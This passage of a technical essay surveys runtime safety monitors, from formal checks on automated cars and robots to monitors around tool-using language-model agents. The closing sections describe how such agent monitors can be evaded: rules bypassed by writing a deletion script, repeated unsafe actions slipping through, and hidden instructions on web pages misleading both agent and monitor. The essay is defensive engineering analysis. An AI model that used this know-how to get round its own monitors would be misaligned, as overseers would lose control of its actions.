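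Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap under a range of braking limits, with both cars travelling at 25 m/s. These are some of their results, rounded to the nearest metre, with braking given as a fraction of gravitational acceleration (g).

| Rear car's braking ability | Front car brakes at up to 1 g | No limit on the front car |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 1.0 g | 41 m | 72 m |
| 0.5 to 0.6 g | 52 m | 84 m |
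| 0.3 to 0.4 g | 100 m | 132 m |
| 0.05 to 0.1 g, as on ice | 695 m | 727 m |

If the monitor used the same worst-case value in all conditions, cars would have to follow each other at 700 metres even on a dry summer road, so it has to adjust its assumptions to match them.

### Changing the assumptions safely

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which an automated vehicle is meant to work. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing it into many small regions, or "micro-ODDs", such as flat dry road or a hill with patches of ice. Engineers prove the safe distance for the worst case within each region and can test that case on a track. The car estimates which region it is in from evidence such as the temperature, the map, weather reports and an occasional test of its brakes. It can also switch regions early, for example by slowing down before a bridge in near-freezing weather.

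This keeps probabilities out of the proof, but the choice of region becomes the weakest part of the safety argument. If a car at 25 m/s keeps the 41-metre gap for good grip and then meets ice, it hits the stopped car ahead at about the same speed. Road conditions can also change without warning, and one example from Koopman and colleagues is a lorry-load of slime eels spilled across a road.

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by a working group that Weast chaired, lists the properties of other road users that a safety model must assume limits for in common driving situations, such as their speed, braking, acceleration and response time. It doesn't prescribe the values. One company could assume that the car ahead brakes at up to 8 m/s² and another could assume 10 m/s², and both could comply, although their gaps in the example would be 79 and 90 metres. Companies must state their assumptions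 under the standard, so a regulator or an expert witness can challenge them, but measurements are still needed to establish whether they are true.

None of these replies addresses where the monitor gets its data. Jackson and colleagues observe that RSS monitors rely on the car's full perception system to locate other road users. This helps the monitors avoid needless braking and missed hazards, but it probably makes the complete monitor too complex to verify.

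### Proving whole manoeuvres

The original rules prevent collisions but don't ensure that the car reaches a particular place, as some backup manoeuvres require. Suppose a car must change lanes twice and stop at a marked point on the hard shoulder. It might keep a safe distance from other road users but change lanes too late to stop there.

Ichiro Hasuo's group at Japan's National Institute of Informatics extended RSS to such tasks with a logic that combines program steps with equations of motion. Its statements have the same general form as the proofs for the wheeled robot, with a goal added: if a condition holds at the start, the manoeuvre will finish, reach its goal and remain safe throughout. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) explains how engineers apply the logic to the pull-over problem. They divide the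 task into stages and work backwards from the last, so that each stage's starting condition becomes the goal of the stage before.

For example, a car at 15 m/s that brakes at 3 m/s² needs 37.5 metres to stop, so it must be on the shoulder at least that far before the stopping point. If each of the two lane changes takes four seconds, the car covers 60 metres during each one. It must therefore begin the second change at least 97.5 metres before the stopping point and the first at least 157.5 metres before it, with a safe gap in the next lane each time. If the car is already too close to begin the first change, the monitor can immediately rule out this pullover. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) applies the same method to junctions.

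The pull-over rule assumes that other vehicles hold a constant speed, which real drivers often don't. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*, therefore layered two monitors. While the other vehicles hold their speed, the car follows the pull-over rule, which guarantees that it will stop safely at the right place. If another vehicle changes speed, the car falls back on ordinary RSS, which allows for this but guarantees only that the car avoids a collision. The researchers proved both guarantees, and in their experiments the car stayed safe and reached the stopping point when that was possible.

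Layers like these show more accurately what remains true when an assumption fails, and they let a reviewer see each assumption. They can't include an assumption that nobody thought of. For example, a proved pull-over rule that described only the surrounding traffic would still have let the Cruise car move with a pedestrian beneath it.

*Slow Down, Move Over* derives monitors from its proof of RSS and also uses them in simulation to measure how close each control decision comes to breaking the rule. Engineers can use these measurements to pick out the most demanding test scenarios.

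### Checking every planned path

Automated cars usually plan several seconds of motion at a time, based on what other road users are most likely to do. Such a plan gives a comfortable ride but is unsafe if someone does something less likely. Online verification therefore checks the plan before the car follows it. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, introduced the approach with test drives at Carnegie Mellon University, and Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) has developed it since. Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, argue for checking plans on the road because there are too many possible traffic situations to verify in advance, even after similar ones are grouped together.

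Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe these steps:

1. The planner, which may be any program, proposes an intended motion.
2. The monitor predicts the region that each other road user could occupy at each moment, given every movement that traffic law permits.
3. It finds the last point on the intended motion from which the car can still escape all those regions. Everything after that point is unverified.
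4. From that point, it plans a fail-safe trajectory that avoids all the regions and ends in a state where the car can remain safe, such as standing still in a suitable place.
5. If this succeeds, the car may follow the intended motion up to the last safe point. If it fails, the car keeps to the last plan that passed, including its fail-safe trajectory.

The car therefore always has a verified escape, as in Black-Box Simplex. The Munich method's predictions allow for sudden turns and stops by other vehicles. Either could defeat the check on the small racing cars that Musau and colleagues tested, because its predictions were based on opponents keeping their speed and direction.

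The drawback is that the regions grow quickly. If a car travelling at 15 m/s may brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 4 m/s², it could be anywhere in a stretch 6 metres long after one second and 49 metres long after three. If the car is already at the speed limit and is assumed to obey it, the stretch after three seconds is only 31 metres long. Even so, the regions would block many sensible plans if the monitor had to verify the whole intended motion, so it verifies only the first part and an escape manoeuvre from it.

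To run faster, the monitor uses simplified models of other road users. These can move more freely than real ones, so the predicted regions are cautious overestimates, like the boxes around reachable sets. Pek and Althoff also restrict the fail-safe trajectory to simple manoeuvres and treat forward and sideways motion separately, which makes the search a convex problem that software can solve quickly and reliably. Treating the motions separately can produce paths that a car can't drive when hard steering and hard braking coincide, which is one reason for keeping the manoeuvres simple. They exclude machine learning from this planner because the planner has to finish on time and an auditor has to be able to examine it.

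### How well the path checks work

The group has tested the method more than a hundred times on a BMW 7-series, in some cases replacing the intended motion with random steering and acceleration. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) describes a separate study based on critical situations from real urban traffic. The researchers connected the monitor to a planner that ignored other road users, and the car still executed only safe trajectories. This is a strong test of the architecture because the planner contributed nothing to safety.

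TUM's *The accident preventers* (2020) adds that the simulations used data from drives in Munich, that the software looks three to six seconds ahead, and that the monitor caused no loss of driving performance. It also says the software evaluates sensor data every millisecond. That is much faster than a driving program needs. Pek and Althoff aimed to keep up with planners that replan at least 20 times a second, which leaves at most 50 milliseconds to compute the prediction and the new escape. A city car at 15 m/s covers 0.75 metres in that time.

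These results support the claim that the method runs in real time and stops bad plans, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would fail. A hundred tests without a collision would be compatible with a true failure rate of 3%. Recorded traffic can't react to the car, so it can't show whether braking or hesitation caused by the monitor would confuse other drivers. The proof also assumes that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it comes into view, an assumption that failed in several fatal crashes.

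Pek and Althoff criticise RSS because it relies on other drivers following common-sense rules, which they may not do. Their own guarantee is similarly limited because it covers only lawful behaviour. They reply that their method updates its prediction when someone is observed breaking a rule, and that if a collision occurs, the record can prove that another person broke the law. The update helps with a driver who is already speeding, but it comes too late for one who runs a red light without warning. Proof of fault settles who is liable but does not prevent the crash.

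Other researchers require the primary function to supply the escape. In the planner described in *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each driving behaviour, such as following a lane, must submit a fail-safe trajectory along with its plan. A verifier checks that the fail-safe trajectory avoids all the space that other road users could occupy in the worst case. The trusted code therefore has less to do, but the system intervenes unnecessarily when a behaviour fails to find an escape that exists.

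### What companies say they run

Company descriptions from 2025 and 2026 suggest that learned driving systems now commonly run with some form of checker, but these descriptions give far less detail than the research papers.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large learned model that predicts the behavior of other road users and generates trajectories for the car. An onboard layer validates those trajectories, and the same model also supplies signals for the validation. If those signals include the positions of obstacles, one error could both produce an unsafe trajectory and let it pass the check. The best published evidence about Waymo's safety is a comparison by the company's own researchers, covering 56.7 million driverless miles, which found fewer injury crashes than human drivers have in the same cities. That comparison covers the whole vehicle and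 can't show how much the validation layer contributed, because no fleet drove without it.

NVIDIA says the system it supplies for the Mercedes-Benz CLA has two complete driving programs. A learned program does most of the driving, and a conventional "classical" safety stack runs beside it. Chief executive Jensen Huang said in January 2026 that an evaluator assesses whether the learned program can handle a situation with confidence and, if not, hands over to the classical one. This resembles Simplex, but a switch based on confidence is weaker than one based on a safety margin, because a learned program can be confident and wrong. The public accounts don't explain how the evaluator makes this assessment or who has verified it.

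Mobileye says that RSS constrains the plans of its automated driving systems, and Koopman and colleagues confirm that its test fleet was using RSS in 2019. Mobileye's evidence is unusual because outsiders can check the formula and the proofs, and have already corrected one of them. They still can't check which values the cars use in service or how often real conditions exceed those values.

Aurora, which began driverless truck operations in Texas in 2025, calls its approach "Verifiable AI". Learned models propose and rank plans within fixed rules that the company calls invariants. An invariant is easy to verify when it concerns a few measured quantities, such as the truck's speed and the speed limit on its map. An invariant that requires a safe distance needs assumptions about braking, as RSS does, and a loaded truck's braking varies more than a car's.

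None of the four companies appears to have published how often its checker intervenes, how many of those interventions are unnecessary, or how many hazards it misses. Outsiders could compare the designs using those three rates. Without them, the companies' descriptions are evidence that a checker exists, but not much evidence of how well it performs.

### What roads add to the aircraft problem

Auto GCAS carries a map of nearly everything it must avoid, but a car's monitor must detect hazards as they appear, and some are hidden until the last moment. If a child could step out from between parked cars a given distance ahead, the car must be slow enough to stop within that distance. With braking of 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.3 seconds, the maximum speeds are as follows.

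| Distance at which the child appears | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| 10 m | 33 km/h |
| 5 m | 22 km/h |
| 2 m | 12 km/h |

Koopman and colleagues point out that traffic would stop if cars treated every parked vehicle as hiding a child about to run out at the worst moment. They suggest adjusting the assumption to the evidence, since the risk is low in the middle of the night, higher near a playground, and very high when a ball rolls into the road. Careful people drive this way, but it replaces a guarantee with an estimate of risk. Predictions that assume lawful movement can also be wrong about where a pedestrian will be, as in the Cruise accident.

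Unlike terrain, other drivers also react to the gap the monitor keeps. On a busy motorway, someone may move into a 79-metre gap. If the newcomer leaves 40 metres, the car behind needs about 20 seconds at 2 m/s slower than the newcomer to restore the full gap, and another driver may move in before then.

The backup manoeuvre is also more dangerous on a road, because a car that brakes needlessly has traffic behind it, while an aircraft that pulls up needlessly usually climbs into empty sky. Suppose a driver follows 30 metres behind at 30 m/s, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s². If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², the driver hits it about three seconds later, with a difference in speed of 15 m/s. If it brakes at 4 m/s², the gap never falls below 16.5 metres. A monitor that plans for gentle braking therefore protects the people behind, as long as it keeps the longer gap ahead that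 this requires. The stopped car may still be a hazard, as in the San Francisco power cut.

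## When the method can be extended to complex software

Nothing in the induction proof is specific to vehicles, so engineers could in principle put the same kind of monitor around a group of cooperating programs, or around a language model that sends emails and edits files. Whether the monitor would still work depends on what the software can do between checks and whether anyone can undo it.

Hobbs and colleagues describe the Robotarium, a laboratory where the method already protects against arbitrary software. Anyone can submit code through a website to drive small wheeled robots around a 12-by-14-foot arena. Verifying each program beforehand would take the operators far too long, so a safety filter treats every program as a black box and adjusts its commands just enough to prevent collisions.

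### Seven conditions

The Robotarium's filter works because the task meets seven conditions.

1. The harm depends on something the monitor can observe. A motion-capture system tracks every robot, so the filter can express "no collisions" as a minimum distance. If the operators wanted to ban programs with no scientific value, no camera could show which programs those were.
2. Something limits what can happen before the next check. If a robot's top speed is 20 centimetres a second, no program can move it more than two centimetres in a tenth of a second. Without such a limit, any state could follow a state that had just passed, and the induction proof would fail at its first step.
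3. A backup is always available and ends in a state where the system can remain. The robots can stop. Stopping isn't always safe for software, because a program that stops halfway through a bank transfer may have debited one account without crediting the other.
4. The check and the response take less time than the harm. Two robots 20 centimetres apart and closing at 40 centimetres a second collide in half a second, which is long enough for a computer to react but not for a person watching a screen.
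5. Every output passes through the monitor. If a program could also reach the motors through a maintenance port, the proof would cover only the commands that took the proper route, and an attacker would use the port.
6. The monitor is simpler than the software it guards and independent of it. Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" and point out that a second monitor to check the first would need a third. The series ends only with a component that engineers can verify directly.
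7. The system can afford the false alarms. If the filter slows a robot needlessly, someone's experiment takes a little longer.

Brat and Pai list five traits of trusted runtime assurance. Each trait describes a finished monitor but depends on some of the conditions, which describe the problem the monitor has to solve.

| Trait | Meaning | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | Easier to specify and validate than the system it observes | A monitor simpler than the software |
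| Benign | Does what its designers intended, and no harm | A safe backup and affordable false alarms |
| Realizable | Has a valid specification that engineers can implement | Observable harm and a limited next step |
| Verifiable | Engineers can show with high assurance that it meets the specification | A monitor simpler than the software |
| Dependable | Works whenever needed, even under faults or attack | Speed, independence and control of every output |

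Careful engineering can't produce a trait if the condition that trait depends on is missing. For example, no team can write a valid specification for a harm that nobody can define in measurable terms.

Even when all seven conditions hold, a monitor may not be worth building. It adds cost, components that can fail, evidence to produce for certification and openings for an attacker. In a sidebar titled "To RTA or not to RTA?", Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one if a simple controller could do the job, or if engineers can test the complex controller exhaustively. They also warn that a monitor may needlessly complicate a system that isn't critical to safety or the mission.

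### Learned controllers of physical systems

Replacing a conventional controller with a neural network changes the primary function but not the vehicle's physics, so most of the conditions still hold. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an early test from a project funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. A neural network guided an aircraft on the ground, using camera images to estimate its distance from the centreline.

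Three conventional methods estimated the same distance. One used GPS velocity, another found the painted line with edge detection, and the third used acceleration from inertial sensors. The software acted on whichever estimate had the highest confidence.

The inertial method needs no outside signal, but its errors grow quickly. An error of 0.01 m/s² in the measured acceleration puts the position off by half a metre after ten seconds and 18 metres after a minute. The design therefore used this method only when the other two were unavailable, starting from their best estimate.

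The monitor could order the aircraft to slow down as well as to halt, which reduced unnecessary stops on the runway. Suppose an aircraft taxiing at 10 m/s heads five degrees off course and brakes at 1.5 m/s². It needs 33 metres to stop and drifts 2.9 metres sideways in that distance. At 5 m/s it needs 8.3 metres and drifts 0.7 metres, so the network has more time to correct itself before a halt becomes necessary.

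To provoke errors, Cofer's team trained the network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer reports no success rate, so these demonstrations show that the design can work but not how often it fails. He also asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network itself. For taxiing they probably can, because GPS measures the aircraft's position directly. This would be much harder for a network that has to recognise a person on the taxiway.

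Nesti and colleagues tested two learned controllers in 2025 and give more detailed measurements. The first, a network with 769 parameters, balanced an inverted pendulum. The monitor used the pendulum's angles and speeds to calculate an index that was 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region from which a simple controller could recover. The simple controller took over when the index reached 1 and returned control to the network when it fell to 0.1.

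Calculating the index took less than 0.4 microseconds. Sending the state to the network and getting a command back took up to 3.98 milliseconds, almost all of the 4-millisecond control cycle. The monitor also switched controllers if the network's command was late, so safety did not depend on the network's timing.

The pendulum's monitor checked only the present state, although the induction proof requires checking the state that the network's command would produce. In theory, one bad command could therefore put the pendulum in a state it could not recover from. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this but left the check out because computing time was limited, the estimated region was conservative and the problem never occurred in their tests. The pendulum also fails the first question in the sidebar, since the simple controller can balance it alone. The researchers chose it because it is a demanding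 test of timing.

Their second machine was a wheeled rover that drove along a corridor at up to 3 m/s. Its lidar produced up to 300,000 points every tenth of a second, which trusted software reduced to three distances, one straight ahead and one 45 degrees to each side. As these distances shrank, the monitor limited the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and then stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor issued a stop command within one cycle. They also simulated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands. The monitor limited the speed in the bends, and the rover finished the course.

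Two conditions were only partly met. The corridor was about two metres wide, so the researchers made the side zones smaller to avoid constant false stops. They considered this acceptable because the network normally drove at no more than 1 m/s. The trusted software was also far from simple, even though the network it guarded had only about 10,700 parameters. It ran on Linux with ROS 2, a large robotics toolkit that the researchers say sometimes behaved unexpectedly.

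Aircraft collision avoidance is an unusually favourable case because engineers already have a table with the right answer for every input. In an early version of ACAS Xu, this table took up more than two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in less than three megabytes. In 2021, Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed adding a "safety net" to such networks. Before deployment, engineers compare the networks with the table, region by region, and keep the original table entries wherever they can't prove that the two agree. In flight, the system uses a simple check of which region the aircraft is in to choose between the network and the table.

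This protects against errors in the networks but not errors in the table, such as those revealed by the counterexamples that Jeannin and Platzer's team found in ACAS X. It also works only for a network that replaces an existing, complete set of answers. Engineers have no such set to check a pedestrian-recognition network against.

### When monitors disagree

A vehicle with several hazards can have one large monitor or several small ones. NASA chose small ones for its Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), which grew out of the work on Auto GCAS. Hook and Skoog explain that separate monitors for terrain, traffic, airspace limits and forced landings are easier to verify than a single monitor for all of them, and that several simple systems are more robust than one complex one. NASA planned to fly the design on a drone with a wingspan of almost 15 feet.

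Separate monitors can issue conflicting commands. Suppose a drone's engine fails and the only open field lies just outside its permitted area. The landing monitor would steer the drone toward the field, while the airspace monitor would turn it back over houses. In EVAA, a component called the Moral Compass selects the command meant to prevent the most serious consequence. It follows written rules about when safety outranks the mission and when human life outranks the aircraft.

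Putting these rules in one place lets a reviewer examine them, but ranking by consequence alone can give poor results. Suppose ignoring one monitor carries a one-in-a-million chance of injuring someone, while ignoring another makes the loss of the drone almost certain. Under a strict ranking, the drone would always guard against the injury, even if it were then certain to crash somewhere unplanned. Brat and Pai recommend weighing the harm from failure against the benefit of success for each response, which requires estimating probability as well as severity.

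### Systems of many components

Conflicts are harder to find when the monitors guard different programs. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a rover that must visit several targets without running out of power. A planning program chooses the next target, and a navigation program steers towards it. If the battery runs low, the planner's backup is to return the rover to the last charging station.

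A monitor on the planner alone can't guarantee that the rover reaches its destination, because the navigation program might take a long detour. A single monitor around the whole system could, but engineers would have to analyse the whole system for every combination of normal and backup controllers. With ten components, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations.

Phan and colleagues instead give each component a contract that states what it assumes and what it guarantees. In the notation below, ⟨p⟩ M ⟨q⟩ means that component M guarantees q as long as p is true:

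if ⟨p⟩ M₁ ⟨q⟩ and ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨p⟩, then ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨q⟩.

The planner, M₁, guarantees that the rover never runs out of power (q) if returning uses no more than a certain amount of energy (p). The rest of the system, M₂, guarantees that returning stays within that limit, without relying on the planner. Together they guarantee q, and engineers can replace either part without repeating the whole proof, provided the new version satisfies the same contract.

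The rover has no map, so its navigation program guarantees the energy limit by retracing its own path. Let F be the energy used since the last station and ε the fraction by which retracing may cost more. The planner orders a return when the battery level B satisfies

B ≤ E_step + E_turn + E_back + (1 + ε)F.

The first three terms cover one more planning cycle at full power, a turn on the spot, and the trip back from wherever that cycle ends. In the test, they totaled 5.6 units of a 100-unit battery.

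The two programs must also switch together. Only the retracing controller meets the energy guarantee, so when the planner commands a return, a signal forces the navigation program to switch to that controller. Without this signal, the rover could be stranded even if each monitor is correct on its own.

In the simulated run that Phan and colleagues describe, the rover turned back with 29.07 units of energy left and reached the station with 0.07. The rule wastes very little energy, but it depends heavily on its assumptions. If the return had used 0.3% more energy, the battery would have run out on the way. The researchers set ε to zero because their simulation contained no errors, and they assumed that the rover could stop and change speed instantly. A real rover would need a value of ε based on measurements.

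A component's contract can refer only to that component's own inputs and outputs, so it can't cover a harm that depends on other variables. Suppose 50 warehouse robots are each allowed to draw 2 kilowatts while charging, and the building can supply 60. If they all charge at once, they draw 100 kilowatts and cut off the power, even though each robot stays within its own limit. Brat and Pai therefore recommend that monitoring cover an entire distributed system.

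A system-wide monitor can misjudge the state of the system because its data comes from different places at slightly different times. Suppose 30 robots are charging, the maximum allowed, and one stops as another starts. If the monitor has the old reading for the first robot and the new reading for the second, it counts 31 and raises a false alarm. If it has the new reading for the first and the old reading for the second, it counts 29 and might allow one robot too many to start.

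Someone also has to recognize that the shared limit exists. Fifty components form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, so analysts can't examine every possible interaction one by one. A backup that looks safe when only one vehicle uses it can cause this kind of harm, as the stranded taxis in San Francisco show.

### Software agents that act through tools

A software agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by calling tools, which can run commands, send messages or buy goods. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends separating a model's capability from its authority, so that the model proposes an action and a runtime monitor determines whether it may take effect. The paper is a research agenda for vehicles and robots, but the same principle suits tool calls, because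 a monitor can check each call before it runs.

*AgentSpec* (2025), by Haoyu Wang, Christopher Poskitt and Jun Sun, is a language for writing such checks. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to delete files, and they are outside the project folder, a rule might require the system to ask the user first. The researchers report that their rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write code, and all hazardous actions in tests with household robots. The checks took milliseconds.

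These results are useful but do not guarantee safety. If a monitor stops 90% of unsafe actions and its misses are independent, the chance that it stops all of ten unsafe actions is 35%. An agent that repeats the same unsafe action in the same form may get past it every time.

Checking every output is possible but takes a lot of work. A rule that blocks the usual delete command doesn't protect files if the agent can write a short program that deletes them. Engineers can close this gap by putting the check in the operating system, which handles every deletion, or by running the agent on an isolated computer. They must do the same for each kind of harm, and an agent with unrestricted internet access can cause harm in a great many ways.

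A monitor for a software agent can be slower than one for a vehicle, because most tool calls can wait, whereas an aircraft keeps moving while its monitor calculates. Human approval is still too slow for routine use. If an agent makes 1,000 calls a day, reviewing them at 30 seconds each takes a person more than eight hours.

A more serious problem is that no physical limit constrains what software can do in its next step. A car can't move 100 metres in a tenth of a second, but one command can empty a database. In *Pro2Guard* (2025), Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tried to predict danger further ahead. Ferrando explains in *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025) that Pro2Guard represents an agent's behaviour as a Markov chain, a set of states with a probability for each move between them, and calculates the chance of reaching an unsafe state.

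Suppose in past runs, an agent that opened a confidential file went on to write an email 20% of the time, and sent 10% of those emails outside the company. The risk of an email leaving the company is therefore 2% when the agent opens the file and 10% once it starts writing an email. With a threshold of 5%, the monitor would intervene when the agent starts writing, before anything has left the company.

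Pro2Guard's developers report that, with low thresholds, it intervened early in up to 93.6% of unsafe household tasks. In driving simulations it predicted every traffic violation and collision, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. However, Pro2Guard predicts the behavior of the primary function, which a car's monitor doesn't have to do. An agent's behavior may change completely with a new model, an unfamiliar task or a web page containing hidden instructions, and probabilities from past runs would then be wrong.

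Many harms also depend on meaning. A monitor can compare a payment with a limit or an address with a list, but a simple comparison can't show whether an email reveals a secret in different words. Ferrando distinguishes syntactic monitoring, which looks for forbidden words or patterns, from semantic monitoring, which enforces rules specific to the subject. The more a check depends on understanding language, the more likely designers are to use another language model to perform it. That monitor may catch many errors, but it is no simpler than the software it checks, and the same misleading text could cause both to fail.

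The backup is often missing as well. Most safeguards respond to danger by refusing to act. In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), Ravi Pandya and colleagues argue that refusal isn't always safe. For example, an assistant that stops responding while it controls a car leaves the car moving. Pandya and colleagues train a monitor to recognise when an agent is heading towards harm and to replace its action with a safer one. In simulations of driving and online commerce, the monitor steered agents away from collisions and bankruptcy without much loss of performance.

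Both of those harms are easy to write as inequalities, because a simulator tracks the distance between two cars and the balance of an account. The monitor learned its safety estimates by trial and error, so the results don't prove that it is safe. Some software harms also have no recovery action. Nobody can take back a secret once a stranger has read it, so the monitor has to judge the message correctly before it is sent.

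Engineers can sometimes create the missing conditions by restricting the agent's tools. With a spending cap of ten purchases an hour at up to £20 each, an agent can't lose more than £200 between hourly checks. If emails are held for ten minutes before they are sent, cancelling them is a safe backup during that time. Regular copies of a database make most deletions reversible. These restrictions are easy to verify because they don't depend on why the agent acts, but they make the agent slower and less useful.

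### The hope of guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues hope to extend such guarantees to far more capable AI using three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The car approaching a wall is a small example, with the equations of braking as the world model, the constraint d ≥ 0 as the safety specification and the induction proof as the verifier's output.

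In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects that a proof is about symbols and applies to the world only if the model is accurate. He argues that the most worrying dangers involve systems, such as human biology, that are too complex to model well enough and whose starting conditions nobody could measure precisely enough.

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replied to such criticisms in 2025. She argued that a world model doesn't have to be exact if it is conservative about what it leaves uncertain, and that the approach is best suited to well-defined applications.

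Reachable sets support her first point, but when Musau's team tested them on a racing car, the network almost never controlled the car if the car's model was very uncertain and its position came from sensors. For a power grid or a factory robot, engineers can probably measure enough to keep the uncertainty small. For harms that depend on what people will believe or do, a model cautious enough to be valid might rule out almost every action, so Dickson's objection still applies to those harms.

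### Monitors drafted by language models

Writing specifications is slow, and Hobbs and colleagues cite a source describing it as arguably the biggest bottleneck in verifying autonomous systems. Language models can help by translating requirements from ordinary English into formulas. Ferrando describes how Cohen and Peled produced monitors this way, repeatedly prompting a model and checking the result.

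Rules drafted by language models contain mistakes. AgentSpec tested rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote for household robots. About 96% of the actions those rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards. A reviewer could find such a monitor convincing because nearly every alarm is correct, even though it misses 29% of hazards.

Zheng and colleagues recommend having a language model draft a monitor and a separate tool, such as a solver or proof checker, test it against the property it is meant to enforce. If the monitor fails, the tool returns an example of the failure, the model revises the monitor, and the tool tests it again. Engineers need to trust only the checker and the specification, not the model. Some properties can't be usefully monitored, however good the model is, because they depend on hidden states or future events, or take too long to compute.

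A proof can't reveal that the specification itself is wrong, as with the faulty R2U2 rule described earlier. Suppose an engineer asks for a rule that "after a warning, the car must brake within five seconds and come to a stop", and the model writes

□(warning → ♢[0,5] brake).

A car that taps its brakes once and drives on satisfies this formula. If the same model writes both the formula and the monitor, the two may agree only because the model misunderstood the requirement. Someone who knows the requirement therefore has to check the formula separately.

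Ferrando also proposes using language models at runtime to suggest what is likely to happen next. He insists that "monitor synthesis and enforcement must remain formal" and that the system should discard any suggestion it can't verify. His proposal is safest when a prediction can only make the monitor act earlier, since a wrong prediction then causes a false alarm at worst. He also suggests that a model could rule out future events, leaving the monitor fewer to consider. A mistake there could hide a real hazard, as when the Cruise car's software predicted that the pedestrian would be out of its way.

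### How the three kinds of system compare

| Condition | Learned controller of a machine | Many interacting components | Software agent using tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable harm | Met for position and speed, harder for recognising objects | Met within a component, but shared limits need a system-wide view | Met for amounts, files and addresses, not for meaning |
| Limited next step | Met by physics | Met if contracts limit what each component can do | Not met unless engineers restrict the tools |
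| Safe backup | Often met by stopping | Met only if components switch together | Met for reversible actions only |
| Fast enough | Met in the tests described here | Harder, because data must travel between components | Usually met, because a tool call can wait |
| Every output checked | Met if only trusted software drives the actuators | Every component needs its own check | Met for a few controlled tools, not for open internet access |
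| Simpler and independent monitor | Met when a direct measurement exists | Met for each monitor, but coordination adds complexity | Met for fixed rules, not when a language model is the judge |
| Affordable false alarms | Depends on the setting: slowing down costs less than stopping | Harder, because one alarm can switch several components | Depends on how often the agent must ask a person |
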